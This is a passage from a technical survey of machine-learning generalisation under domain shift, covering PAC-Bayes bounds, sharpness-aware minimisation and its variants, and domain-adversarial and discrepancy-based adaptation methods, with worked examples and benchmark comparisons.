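| Bound | Random weights | 21.65% | 5.13% | 2.57% |
| Bound | Weights trained on half the data | 1.55% | 1.04% | 1.05% |
| Training loss plus scaled-down KL term | Random weights | 36.45% | 1.54% | 0.88% |
| Training loss plus scaled-down KL term | Weights trained on half the data | 5.38% | 1.04% | 0.82% |
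| Plain training with dropout | – | – | – | 0.92% |

A certificate of 1.55% is tight for an actual error of 1.04%, but that tightness depends on the prior. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained the prior's centre on half of the images in the ordinary way and computed the certificate on the other half. The prior's centre had a test error of 1.04% before any training on the bound, and the KL divergence per example afterwards was only 0.0001. Training on the bound therefore barely changed the network, and the certificate works much like a test on held-out images.

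The rows with a scaled-down KL term come from an older objective, $\hat L_S(Q) + \eta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)/n$, with $\eta$ between 0.00001 and 0.1. This objective gave the lowest test error in the table, 0.82%, but much looser certificates. With a random prior, the proper bound gives a tighter certificate (21.65% against 36.45%), but the network trained on it makes almost three times as many errors when it uses the centre of $Q$. A valid upper bound can therefore be far too strong as a penalty. However, the older objective's advantage over plain training, which had 0.92% test error, is only 10 images in a test set of 10,000.

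The certificates were more useful for choosing between training runs. More than 600 runs used a tenth of the MNIST training data, with different learning rates, dropout rates and noise widths. Runs with lower certificates tended to have lower test error, most clearly for the noisy networks. The test images all came from the source domain.

### The missing term under domain shift

A PAC-Bayes bound assumes that the training and test examples come from the same distribution, so it needs an extra term for the difference between target and source loss, $L_T - L_S$, to cover a target domain. *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (Germain, Habrard and colleagues, 2017) bases this term on how often two models drawn from the posterior $Q$ disagree.

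For a two-class problem the idea follows from simple counting. Draw two models independently from $Q$. If they disagree on an image, exactly one of them is wrong. If they agree, either both are right or both are wrong. Writing $d$ for the share of images on which they disagree and $e$ for the share on which both are wrong, the average error rate is $d/2 + e$. The difference between the domains is then

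$$L_T(Q) - L_S(Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}(d_T - d_S) + (e_T - e_S).$$

Suppose the two models disagree on 10% of the X-rays at the source hospital and are both wrong on 5%, so their average error there is 10%. At the target hospital they disagree on 30%, so their average error is 15% plus the share on which both are wrong. That makes the error 20% if the share is still 5%, but 40% if it has risen to 25%.

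Unlabelled target images are enough to measure disagreement. According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory*, the remaining term cannot be estimated or controlled without target labels, since two models that make the same mistake still agree. The algorithm in *PAC-Bayesian Theorems for Domain Adaptation with Specialization to Linear Classifiers* (2015) drops the term, assuming it is negligible whenever disagreement changes little between domains. It then minimises source error and the change in disagreement together.

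Averaging over $Q$ has an advantage over worst-case measures. *An Improvement to the Domain Adaptation Bound in a PAC-Bayesian context* (2015) notes that the averaged measure of disagreement is always smaller than an older distance between domains, which considers the worst pair of classifiers in a whole class. Germain, Habrard and colleagues (2015), in *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation*, proved another bound, in which the divergence between domains is a ratio that sets how much the source error counts relative to disagreement on the target. Their analysis favours concentrating on regions where the source data are informative. They derived practical algorithms from both bounds, but for linear classifiers, not deep networks.

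### From noisy weights to sharpness-aware minimisation

Averaging a loss over random noise in millions of weights is awkward. In 2021, Foret and colleagues replaced the average with a worst case to get *sharpness-aware minimisation* (SAM), which trains an ordinary network with a single setting of the weights.

The argument starts from a PAC-Bayes bound in which $Q$ is a bell curve around the weights $\theta$. Most draws from $Q$ fall within some distance $\rho$ of $\theta$, so the average loss over the draws is at most the worst loss within that distance, apart from a small correction. The KL divergence turns into a term that depends on the size of the weights relative to $\rho$. The result is a bound of the form

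$$L_S(\theta) \le \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert_2 \le \rho} \hat L_S(\theta + \epsilon) + \text{a term that grows with } \lVert\theta\rVert_2/\rho.$$

SAM minimises the first part of the bound and leaves the size of the weights to weight decay, which discards most of the bound. Le, Ngo Van and colleagues (2025), in *Sharpness-Guided Group Relative Policy Optimization via Probability Shaping*, give a version for any bounded loss, adapting the proof by Foret and colleagues. With a million weights of total norm 10, a radius of 0.05 and 60,000 examples, the discarded term in their version is more than 50 times the constant that bounds the loss. The theorem therefore explains where SAM's objective comes from, but it does not justify using sharpness as a numerical estimate of the gap.

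*Sharpness* is the amount by which the training loss rises at the worst point within the radius:

$$\hat G(\theta) = \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert_2 \le \rho} \hat L_S(\theta+\epsilon) - \hat L_S(\theta).$$

SAM's objective is the training loss plus a sharpness penalty, which is the most the loss can rise when the weights move a distance of up to $\rho$. At a minimum whose largest curvature is $h$, the sharpness is about $h\rho^2/2$. With $\rho = 0.05$, that is 0.125 for a curvature of 100 and 0.00125 for a curvature of 1. If two such minima have the same training loss, SAM's objective is lower at the flatter one.

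Finding the exact worst point would be too expensive. As Schapiro and Zhao (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Role of Sharpness-Aware Minimization Algorithms for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, explain, SAM makes two approximations. It treats the loss as a straight slope near $\theta$, in which case the worst direction is directly uphill:

$$\epsilon^* = \rho\,\frac{\nabla \hat L_S(\theta)}{\lVert \nabla \hat L_S(\theta)\rVert_2}.$$

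It also ignores the fact that $\epsilon^*$ itself changes with $\theta$, which removes a second-order term from the gradient. Each training step then works like this:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current weights.
2. Move a distance $\rho$ uphill along it.
3. Compute the gradient again at the new point.
4. Go back to the original weights and take a downhill step using the second gradient.

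Each step needs two gradients instead of one, so training costs about twice as much.

A single weight $w$ shows the effect. Take the loss $50w^2$, which has curvature 100, with a learning rate of 0.01 and $w = 0.01$. Ordinary gradient descent reaches the minimum at zero in one step. SAM first moves uphill by 0.05 to 0.06, where the gradient is 6, and uses that gradient to step from 0.01 to −0.05. It then alternates between 0.05 and −0.05 forever, with a loss of 0.125 at both points. With curvature 1, the same procedure settles within about 0.0003 of the minimum. SAM thus has difficulty staying at the bottom of a sharp valley, and may end up in a flatter one if one is nearby.

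### Rescaling the weights

In ReLU networks, sharpness has the same weakness as the raw margin. Scaling one layer's weights up and the next layer's down can change sharpness greatly without changing any prediction.

Sharpness cannot determine the generalisation gap by itself, because two weight settings can differ in sharpness but compute the same function, and so have the same gap on any data. Suppose a network multiplies its input by $w_1 w_2$, the correct product is 1, and the loss is $(w_1w_2 - 1)^2/2$. The settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both give zero loss and identical predictions on every input from any domain. At (1, 1), moving the weights a distance of 0.05 raises the loss by at most about 0.0026. At (10, 0.1), adding 0.05 to the second weight raises the product to 1.5 and the loss by 0.125, so the second setting is nearly fifty times sharper by this measure.

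*Adaptive SAM* (ASAM), which Kwon and colleagues proposed in 2021, replies to this objection by measuring each perturbation relative to the size of the weight. Its uphill step is

$$\epsilon^* = \rho\,\frac{T^2\,\nabla \hat L_S(\theta)}{\lVert T\,\nabla \hat L_S(\theta)\rVert_2},$$

where $T$ is a diagonal matrix with the absolute value of each weight on its diagonal. (For biases, the constants that a layer adds, the entry is 1.) Large weights move further than small ones. In the example, both weights now change by the same proportion, about 3.5%, so the product rises to 1.07 and the loss by 0.0026 at both settings.

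The objection weakens sharpness as a measure more than it weakens SAM as a training method. Training starts from ordinary initial weights and rarely reaches values as unequal as (10, 0.1), so comparisons between solutions of similar scale may still be meaningful. The correction also made little difference in Schapiro and Zhao's experiments, where SAM averaged 70.0% and ASAM 69.9% on four shifted datasets.

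### Why flatness might help on another domain

The theory so far concerns sampling error. The usual argument for using SAM under domain shift is that a change of domain resembles a change of weights. *DGSAM* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work showing that, for two domains and a given network, some change to the weights makes the loss on one domain equal to the original network's loss on the other. On this argument, if the loss changes little when the weights change, it should also change little when the domain changes.

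The argument is weak because $v$ can be much larger than the radius within which SAM tests flatness. The X-ray classifier's loss rises from 0.25 at the first hospital to 0.60 at the second. In a valley with curvature 1, raising the loss by 0.35 takes a move of 0.84, about 17 times the usual SAM radius of 0.05. Flatness within 0.05 does not guarantee anything at that distance. The argument also does not show that the domain shift corresponds to the direction that SAM tests.

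Zou, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization Bounds via Sharpness*, provide a more careful connection. They divide the space of possible labelled examples into $K$ cells and prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$L_T \le \hat L_S + M d + 2\varepsilon + 3M\sqrt{\frac{2K\ln 2 + 2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $M$ is the largest possible loss. The distance $d$ is the difference between the shares of source and target examples in each cell, summed over all cells. The constant $\varepsilon$ limits how much the loss varies within a cell. A shift that only moves examples within their cells leaves $d$ at zero and raises the loss by at most $2\varepsilon$.

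Sharpness enters only through $\varepsilon$. Zou and colleagues prove an upper bound on $\varepsilon$ that rises with the sharpness of the trained network. A flat minimum can therefore limit the damage from small changes within cells, but it does not reduce $d$. If the target examples fall entirely in cells without source examples, as sketches might for a model trained on photographs, $d$ is 2 and the generalisation bound is vacuous. Using fewer, larger cells reduces $d$ and the last term but allows more variation inside each cell. With 60,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the last term is $0.15M$ for 100 cells and $0.46M$ for 1,000.

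There are also several conditions on the result that links $\varepsilon$ to sharpness:

- The network has one hidden layer with random, fixed weights, and training changes only the output weights.
- The loss is convex in the network's output.
- Within each cell, the curvature of the loss changes smoothly with the example.
- In each cell that contains training data, the training example with the highest loss lies close to a point where the loss is at its minimum for that cell.

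Even then, the result holds only with a certain probability over the random hidden weights. The deep networks used on image benchmarks do not meet the first condition.

This theorem also defines sharpness differently from SAM, as the squared norm of the trained weights multiplied by the sum of the curvatures in all directions. The rescaling that makes SAM's measure unreliable does not change this product. In the two-weight example, with $w_2$ as the trained output weight, it is 1 at both settings. But SAM does not minimise this product, so the theorem supports SAM only indirectly. Measuring $d$ also requires labelled target data, because the cells cover inputs and labels together, so the full bound cannot be used as a training penalty.

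### Eight versions of SAM on four shifts

Schapiro and Zhao compared the original SAM and seven variants with Adam, a standard training algorithm. They trained the models on one source domain, without access to the target, and tested them on four shifts. The first moved the pixel values of handwritten digits from the range 0–1 to the range 1–2, and the second rotated the digits by 60 degrees. The third used a table of forest data, with source locations near water and target locations far from it. The fourth used American school portraits from 1905 to 2013, with models trained on the oldest portraits to classify gender in the newest.

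| Method | Rotated digits | Colour-shifted digits | Forest cover | Portraits | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 25.3 | 85.0 | 69.8 | 86.4 | 66.6 |
| SAM | 26.1 | 93.9 | 72.3 | 87.8 | 70.0 |
| ASAM | 26.1 | 93.7 | 72.7 | 87.2 | 69.9 |
| FriendlySAM | 26.8 | 95.6 | 73.6 | 90.8 | 71.7 |
| NoSAM | 24.8 | 95.3 | 72.5 | 87.7 | 70.1 |

Schapiro and Zhao report that SAM beat Adam by 4.76% on average, which is the mean of the relative gains on the four datasets. The mean gain in accuracy was 3.4 percentage points. About two-thirds of that came from the colour-shifted digits, where SAM gained 8.9 points and Adam's results varied a lot between runs (a spread of 4.9 points). The average gain on the other three datasets was 1.6 points. Neither method performed well under the rotation.

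The other headline figure, an 8.01% gain for the strongest variants, comes from picking the best of the eight separately for each dataset by its accuracy on the target, which requires target labels. The best single variant on average was FriendlySAM, which removes the part of the uphill direction that all batches share. It beat Adam by 5.1 points.

The baseline is also questionable, because Adam used a learning rate of 0.001 while SAM, which used Adam for its downhill steps, used 0.01. Schapiro and Zhao describe both rates as the default setting of the same software, so one may be a misprint. If both are correct, the learning rate could explain some of the difference in results. A fair test would tune it for each method.

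The variants also cast doubt on whether low sharpness explains SAM's gains. NoSAM applies the uphill step only to a network's normalisation layers, which rescale the signals between other layers and hold a small fraction of the weights. On average, it did as well as SAM, which perturbs all the weights. This fits a 2023 finding by Wen and colleagues that low sharpness alone does not account for all of SAM's benefits. Schapiro and Zhao cite that finding after a similar mismatch between their experiments and their theory. When models adapted step by step through unlabelled intermediate domains, SAM gained 0.82% on average over Adam. But their sharpness-based bound for this setting was, in the limit, no better than an existing self-training bound that does not involve sharpness.

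### Several source domains

With several source domains, the simplest approach is to pool the data and apply SAM to the total loss. Later methods change what SAM minimises, how it perturbs the weights, or how training uses the intermediate weights.

*Sharpness-aware gradient matching* (SAGM, 2023) starts from the observation that a low loss at the perturbed weights does not by itself mean a flat minimum. Jiang, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *GAQAT*, describe its three aims: a low training loss, a low perturbed loss $\hat L_p(\theta) = \hat L_S(\theta + \epsilon^*)$, and a small *surrogate gap*, which is the perturbed loss minus the training loss. SAGM pursues all three by minimising

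$$\hat L_S(\theta) + \hat L_p\bigl(\theta - \alpha \nabla \hat L_S(\theta)\bigr),$$

where $\alpha$ is a small constant. The second term is the perturbed loss after a small ordinary training step. It is low if a step that reduces the training loss also reduces the perturbed loss, that is, if the two gradients point in similar directions. In practice the change from SAM is slight. SAGM computes its second term at a distance of $\rho - \alpha\lVert\nabla \hat L_S(\theta)\rVert_2$ uphill. With a radius of 0.05, an $\alpha$ of 0.001 and a gradient of length 1, that distance is 0.049. So SAGM is close to an equal mixture of ordinary training and SAM, with a slightly shorter uphill step where the slope is steep.

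Jiang, Meng and colleagues also found that average accuracy on hidden PACS domains fell by 28.36% when they combined sharpness-aware training with rounding the network's weights to 4 bits. Rounding perturbs the weights, which flat minima might be expected to tolerate. The researchers attribute the drop to conflicting gradients in the parameters that control the rounding, so it may be due to unstable training and not evidence against flatness.

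DGSAM, the method of Song and colleagues, addresses the problem that the average loss can be flat at a point where the loss on each domain is sharp. Suppose one domain has the loss $10\,|w - 0.05|$ and another $10\,|w + 0.05|$. Their average is 0.5 everywhere between −0.05 and 0.05, so its sharpness at $w = 0$ for a radius of 0.05 is zero. But moving by 0.05 in either direction doubles the loss on one domain, from 0.5 to 1.0. Song and colleagues call such points "fake flat minima". The sharpness of the average loss can never exceed the average sharpness of the separate losses, because it uses the same perturbation for every domain, while the separate sharpness values each use the worst perturbation for their own domain. Any error from pooling the domains is therefore an underestimate, and training with the pooled penalty tends to favour points where sharpness is underestimated.

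DGSAM perturbs the weights with one domain at a time. With $S$ source domains, a training step goes as follows:

1. Put the domains in random order.
2. Compute the first domain's gradient and move a distance $\rho$ uphill along it.
3. From there, do the same with the second domain, and so on to the last, storing every gradient.
4. Compute the first domain's gradient once more at the final point, because its earlier gradient came from unperturbed weights.
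5. Return to the original weights and move downhill along a rescaled sum of all the stored gradients.

For $S$ source domains, this takes $S+1$ single-domain gradients, while SAM takes $2S$. With three source domains, that is 4 gradients instead of 6. On PACS, Song and colleagues measured 22% less training time per step than with SAM.

On DomainNet, training with DGSAM gave lower sharpness than training with SAM, both on average across the five source domains (2.98 against 4.79) and on the unseen domain (42.46 against 70.59). But with both methods, sharpness was about 14 times higher on the unseen domain than on the source domains, so the source figures were a very poor forecast of how the network would behave there.

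SWAD, which Cha and colleagues introduced in 2021, seeks flat minima without a penalty or the second gradient that SAM needs. It averages the weights from many steps of a single training run, taken while the validation loss on the source domains stays near its lowest value. Weights that move around a valley in the loss average out near its middle. In the one-weight example above, SAM keeps jumping between −0.05 and 0.05, but the average of the two is zero, the true minimum.

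The table gives the accuracies that Song and colleagues report for the hidden domain, averaged over the domains of each dataset. All methods start from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet.

| Method | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training (ERM) | 85.5 | 77.3 | 67.0 | 47.0 | 42.3 | 63.8 |
| SAM | 85.8 | 79.4 | 69.6 | 43.3 | 44.3 | 64.5 |
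| SAGM | 86.6 | 80.0 | 70.1 | 48.8 | 45.0 | 66.1 |
| SWAD | 88.1 | 79.1 | 70.6 | 50.0 | 46.5 | 66.9 |
| DGSAM | 88.5 | 81.4 | 70.8 | 49.9 | 45.5 | 67.2 |
| DGSAM with SWAD | 88.7 | 80.9 | 71.4 | 51.1 | 47.1 | 67.8 |

SAM gains only 0.7 points on average over plain training, and it loses 3.7 points on TerraIncognita, the camera-trap pictures. The later methods do clearly better, but the table doesn't show that the sharpness penalty is responsible, since SWAD has no such penalty and comes within 0.3 points of DGSAM. Song and colleagues consider the comparison with SWAD not entirely fair, because SWAD combines many networks from one run while DGSAM returns a single one. Adding SWAD to DGSAM improved the average by 0.6 points, so the two methods don't seem to do exactly the same thing.

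The figures for the other methods come from earlier papers, so some methods may have been tuned more thoroughly than others. The averages also don't show where the gains occur. On PACS, SAGM gained little or nothing on cartoons and sketches, the two domains where plain training did worst. DGSAM improved on both and lost slightly on photographs, the easiest domain. Gains on cartoons and sketches are more relevant to domain shift than a higher score on photographs, which the pretrained network already handles well.

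### Sharpness in language-model training

Le and colleagues applied the same reasoning to language models that learn from automatically checked answers. In *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), the model writes several answers to each question and a program scores them. Training then makes the tokens (words or pieces of words) of above-average answers more likely, and those of below-average answers less likely. Le and colleagues' variant, GRPO-SG, gives each token a weight that rises with the probability the model assigned to it. This reduces the influence of low-probability tokens, which tend to produce large gradients.

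GRPO-SG relies on SAM's first-order approximation, in which sharpness is about $\rho$ times the length of the gradient. If that approximation is right, shorter gradients mean lower sharpness. GRPO-SG avoids SAM's extra computation because it doesn't move the weights uphill or compute a second gradient. Le and colleagues report that accuracy on logic puzzles rose from 0.42 to 0.63 with Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. On question-answering tasks that use tools, the average share of exactly correct answers rose from 13.84% to 27.29%.

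These gains are large, but their connection to sharpness is loose. Reweighting the tokens changes the objective itself, which can shorten the gradient without making any minimum flatter relative to the others, just as multiplying the objective by a half would. The derivation also leaves out a term for shift. The training answers come from an earlier version of the model, while the ideal answers would come from a different distribution. Le and colleagues include this difference in their bound but ignore it when they derive the training objective, just as the PAC-Bayes method for linear classifiers drops the term that it cannot estimate.

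## Penalising the distance between source and target data

Sharpness is computed from source data alone, so it cannot reflect how much a particular target differs from the source. With unlabelled target data, a method can measure the distance between source and target inputs and add it to the training loss. The network then learns internal features that look alike in both domains, so a classifier trained on the source features may also work on the target features.

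### A bound on target error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the bound on which most of these methods draw. It applies to two-class problems and to every classifier $h$ in some class $\mathcal H$, such as all linear classifiers:

$$\mathrm{err}_T(h) \le \mathrm{err}_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(S,T) + \beta.$$

- $\mathrm{err}_S(h)$ and $\mathrm{err}_T(h)$ are the error rates of $h$ on new source and target data.
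- $d(S,T)$ is the *divergence* between the domains. For any two classifiers in $\mathcal H$, compare how often they disagree on source inputs with how often they disagree on target inputs. The divergence is twice the largest such difference, so it lies between 0 and 2.
- $\beta$ is the *joint error*, the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in $\mathcal H$ achieves.

To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the classifier with the lowest joint error. Whenever $h$ is wrong on a target image, either $h^*$ is also wrong or the two disagree, so the target error of $h$ is at most the target error of $h^*$ plus their rate of disagreement on the target. Their target disagreement rate exceeds their source disagreement rate by at most half the divergence. They can disagree on a source image only if one of them is wrong, so their source disagreement rate is at most the sum of their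 source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

Suppose an X-ray classifier misclassifies 5% of images at the source hospital, the divergence is 0.2, and the best joint classifier misclassifies 2% of images at each hospital. The target error is then at most 5% + 10% + 4% = 19%.

Labelled source data are enough to estimate the source error, and unlabelled inputs from both domains are enough for the divergence, but estimating the joint error requires target labels. Ben-David and colleagues assume that the joint error is small, because if no classifier does well on both domains, there is little hope of finding a good one by training on the source. Methods based on the bound therefore penalise the divergence and leave out the joint error.

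The distance compares the domains only on sets of inputs where two classifiers in $\mathcal H$ disagree. A distance over every possible set of inputs could not be estimated accurately from a finite sample, and it would also count differences that no classifier in $\mathcal H$ would respond to. The restriction solves both problems in principle, but in practice the correction for finite samples is still large. For linear classifiers on 200 features, with 60,000 unlabelled images from each domain and a failure probability of 0.05, the correction adds about 1.1 to the bound, which makes the bound vacuous whatever the other terms are. The bound is therefore more useful for suggesting a penalty than for forecasting an error rate.

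### The proxy distance

A classifier can measure the distance between domains by trying to tell them apart. Take equal numbers of source and target inputs, label them by domain, train a classifier on one half of them and measure its error rate $\epsilon$ on the other half. The *proxy distance* is

$$\hat d = 2(1 - 2\epsilon).$$

If the domain classifier is wrong on 10% of inputs, the proxy distance is 1.6. If it is wrong on 45%, which is little better than guessing, the distance is 0.2. The bound includes half the distance, so the estimate of target error increases by 0.8 in the first case and 0.1 in the second.

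Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues introduced this proxy in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (2006) and warned that it does not give a valid upper bound on target error. Finding the best linear domain classifier is computationally intractable, so they train one on a substitute loss that is easier to minimise. The trained classifier errs more often than the best one, which makes the domains look closer than they are. If the best error rate is 10% but the trained classifier's is 20%, the proxy is 1.2 instead of 1.6.

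The proxy can also be too low because the domain classifier is too simple. Suppose a single feature lies between −1 and 1 on the source, and is either −2 or 2 on the target, equally often. A classifier with one threshold at best misclassifies half the target inputs and no source inputs, so its error rate is 25% and the proxy distance is 1. But two such classifiers, with thresholds at −1.5 and 1.5, can disagree on every source input and on no target input, so the divergence in the bound is 2. Both problems lead to underestimates, which are the more dangerous kind of error for a penalty according to Streeter's slack formula.

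The 2006 experiments show why the distance alone is not enough. The task was part-of-speech tagging, with 100 labelled sentences of financial news as the source data and biomedical abstracts as the target.

| Features | Training loss | Proxy distance | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (3 million) | 0.003 | 1.796 | 25.3% |
| Random projection to 200 | 0.254 | 0.223 | 56.1% |
| Structural correspondence learning | 0.070 | 0.211 | 21.6% |

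Structural correspondence learning, which describes each word by how often it occurs with features that are common in both domains, reduced the distance and kept most of the information the tagger needed. The random projection reduced the distance almost as much but destroyed useful information, and its error was more than twice that of the original features. It still scores much better than the original features when half the distance is added to the training loss and lower sums are preferred. The sums are 0.90 for the original features, 0.37 for the random projection and 0.18 for structural correspondence learning, though they are only rough because the training loss here is not an error rate.

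### Domain-adversarial training

Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, made the domain classifier part of the network. Their *domain-adversarial neural network* (DANN) has a feature extractor, a label predictor and a domain classifier, and the last two both take the extracted features as input. For images, a training step works as follows:

1. Take a batch with 64 labelled source images and 64 unlabelled target images, and compute their features.
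2. Compute the label predictor's loss $L_y$ on the source images.
3. Compute the domain classifier's loss $L_d$ on all the images.
4. Update the label predictor to lower $L_y$, and the domain classifier to lower $L_d$.
5. Update the feature extractor to lower $L_y$ and *raise* $L_d$.

With $\theta_f$ for the weights of the feature extractor and $\mu$ for the learning rate, the last update is

$$\theta_f \leftarrow \theta_f - \mu\left(\frac{\partial L_y}{\partial \theta_f} - \lambda\,\frac{\partial L_d}{\partial \theta_f}\right).$$

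Ordinary training software would add the two gradients instead of subtracting one from the other. Ganin and colleagues therefore insert a *gradient reversal layer* between the feature extractor and the domain classifier. The layer passes the features forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by −1 on the way back, and the rest of training is standard. If a larger value of some feature would help the domain classifier, the reversed gradient pushes the feature extractor to make that value smaller.

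The gap estimate $\hat G$ in this method is the negative of the domain classifier's loss. A classifier that gives the correct domain a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11 per image, and one that always outputs 0.5 has a loss of 0.69. Making the domains harder to tell apart can therefore lower $\hat G$ from −0.11 to −0.69. In the image experiments, $\lambda$ starts at 0, reaches 0.46 after a tenth of training and is about 0.99 by the halfway point. This schedule limits the domain classifier's influence while it is still unreliable.

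For smaller networks, Ganin and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by *reverse validation*. They trained a model on labelled source data and unlabelled target data, then used it to label the target data. They then trained a second model in the opposite direction, from the target data with these predicted labels to the source, and checked it against the real source labels. This requires no target labels, but it favours predictions that are consistent in both directions, even if they are wrong.

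On Amazon product reviews, with 12 pairs of source and target categories, DANN beat the same network without the penalty on nine pairs, tied on one and lost on two. Its average accuracy was only 0.2 percentage points higher (76.3% against 76.1%). A separate method for learning features from noisy copies of the reviews raised the plain network's average to 80.3%, and adding DANN raised it to 81.3%. But these features increased the proxy distance, which Ganin and colleagues acknowledge seems to contradict the theory. A bound can rise while the error falls, so the result doesn't strictly contradict the theory, but it does make the distance a doubtful predictor of error. Vedantam and colleagues later tested the distance as a predictor more widely.

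The results were better on some image tasks. When the source was computer-generated digits and the target was photographed house numbers, DANN closed almost 80% of the accuracy gap between training on the source alone and training on labelled target images. It failed when the source was MNIST's handwritten digits, with the same target.

### CORAL and maximum mean discrepancy

Two simpler distances need no domain classifier. *CORAL*, short for correlation alignment, compares how the features vary together in each domain. If $C_S$ and $C_T$ are the covariance matrices of $k$ features on the source and target, the penalty is

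$$\frac{1}{4k^2}\,\lVert C_S - C_T\rVert_F^2,$$

which is the sum of the squared differences between their entries, rescaled. *Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) uses a kernel $\kappa$, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. Its square is the average similarity within the source, plus the average similarity within the target, minus twice the average similarity between them:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb E[\kappa(s,s')] + \mathbb E[\kappa(t,t')] - 2\,\mathbb E[\kappa(s,t)].$$

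Here $s$ and $s'$ are independent draws from the source, and $t$ and $t'$ from the target. Suppose one feature is 1 or 3 on the source and 0 or 4 on the target, with equal probabilities. Both means are 2, so MMD with a linear kernel, which compares only means, is zero. The variances are 1 and 4, so the CORAL penalty is 2.25. If the target values were 11 and 13 instead, CORAL would be zero and linear MMD would be large. With a Gaussian kernel, MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical, although estimates from small batches are noisy.

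Both penalties are calculated directly from each batch, so the feature extractor does not have to be trained against a domain classifier. If no target data are available, the same calculations can be used to match the source domains to one another, but they then give no information about the target.

### Distances that depend on the loss

Cortes, Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2019) argue in *Adaptation Based on Generalized Discrepancy* that the main drawback of measures like MMD is that they ignore both the loss function and the class of models. Suppose the second hospital prints its name in the corner of every X-ray. A domain classifier could then separate the hospitals perfectly, but the name is harmless if none of the diagnostic models being considered respond to that corner.

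The *discrepancy* generalises the divergence by using any loss in place of disagreement between two models. For each pair of models, take the average loss of one measured against the other's predictions; the discrepancy is the largest difference in this average between the two domains, over all pairs. With the 0–1 loss, it is half the divergence in the bound. Cortes and colleagues point out that it can be too conservative, because the pair with the largest difference may include models that training would never choose.

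The alternative method starts with a set of candidate labellings of the target inputs. For each model, it computes the highest and lowest target loss under these labellings and uses the midpoint in the training objective. If the losses range from 0.20 to 0.50, the model's estimated target loss is 0.35. The estimate is already in units of loss, so it needs no conversion, and if the true labelling is among the candidates, it is wrong by at most 0.15. However, the candidates are difficult to choose without target labels. The method also uses kernel models, for which the optimisation is convex, instead of deep networks.

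For deep networks, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Theory and Algorithm for Domain Adaptation*, make the distance less cautious by fixing one of the two models. Their *disparity discrepancy* compares only the current classifier $h$ with every other classifier $h'$:

$$d_h(S,T) = \max_{h'}\bigl[\Pr\nolimits_T(h' \ne h) - \Pr\nolimits_S(h' \ne h)\bigr].$$

If some classifier $h'$ disagrees with the current classifier on 2% of source images and 30% of target images, and no other classifier gives a larger difference, the distance is 0.28. If the current classifier has a source error of 5%, its target error is then at most 33% plus the joint error. The *margin disparity discrepancy* (MDD) replaces simple disagreement with a graded score that is zero only if $h'$ prefers the current classifier's answer by at least a chosen margin.

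In training, an auxiliary classifier serves as $h'$. It learns to agree with the main classifier on source images and disagree on target images, while a gradient reversal layer trains the feature extractor to prevent this. When Zhang and colleagues trained the auxiliary classifier without adjusting the features to counter it, MDD soon reached 1, its maximum. The estimate therefore allows for a 100% target error when the network is flexible enough to treat the two sets of images in opposite ways. The plain network's actual error on the same task was 37.5%. Using the estimate as a penalty still improved accuracy, even though it was useless for predicting the error.

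### Results on benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues compared several distances on OfficeHome and Office-31, a set of 4,652 pictures of office objects from Amazon's website, a webcam and a digital SLR. Each run used one domain as the labelled source and another as the unlabelled target. The table gives average target accuracy with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet.

| Method | Distance | Office-31 | OfficeHome |
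|---|---|---|---|
| Source only | None | 76.1 | 46.1 |
| DAN | MMD | 80.4 | 56.3 |
| DANN | Domain classifier | 82.2 | 57.6 |
| CDAN | Domain classifier that also uses label predictions | 87.7 | 65.8 |
| MDD | Margin disparity discrepancy | 88.9 | 68.1 |

Penalising distance raised accuracy far more than MetaReg or SAM did, but with access to target images. The gains depend on how different the domains are. DANN raised accuracy from 68.4% to 82.0% when the source was Amazon pictures and the target was webcam pictures. When the source was webcam pictures and the target was SLR pictures, the plain network already scored 99.3% and DANN scored 99.1%.

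Newer tests give a different ranking. *Simulations of Common Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Algorithms for Image Classification* (2025) compared methods on Modern Office-31, which has a fourth domain of synthetic images. DANN gained 9.4% over a plain ResNet-50 and did better than several more recent methods, while Deep CORAL gained only 0.4%. However, the comparison reports the highest accuracy reached on the target test data during training, which can't be identified without target labels. This could favour methods whose accuracy peaks and then falls.

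Better pretraining may have made these penalties less valuable. *PAS* (2026), which proposes a way to estimate target accuracy before adaptation, summarises several earlier findings. A 2022 comparison found that the best pretrained networks, without any target data, beat the best adaptation methods. With modern pretrained networks, older adaptation methods did better than the newest ones, no method was best on every benchmark, and adaptation sometimes lowered target accuracy. MDD's 22-point gain on OfficeHome is therefore a poor guide to how much the penalty would improve a current network.

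### How matching can raise the target error

The features affect every term in the bound, including the joint error, which nobody can measure. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the divergence falls to zero while the joint error rises from 0 to 1.

In their example, source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0 and are positive above −0.5. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2 and are positive below 1.5. The rule "positive between −0.5 and 1.5" classifies both domains correctly. If the feature extractor adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input, both domains are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so every distance between them is zero. But the positives are now in the upper half of that interval for the source and the lower half for the target. Because the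 same input has opposite labels in the two domains, any classifier's two error rates add up to 1.

A better feature extractor would map each target input $x$ to $2-x$. The domains would match just as well, and the positives would be in the upper half of both. The source error and the distance are zero with either extractor, so the training objective cannot distinguish a target error of 0% from one of 100%. Reverse validation couldn't either, because a classifier trained on the wrong target labels recovers the correct source labels.

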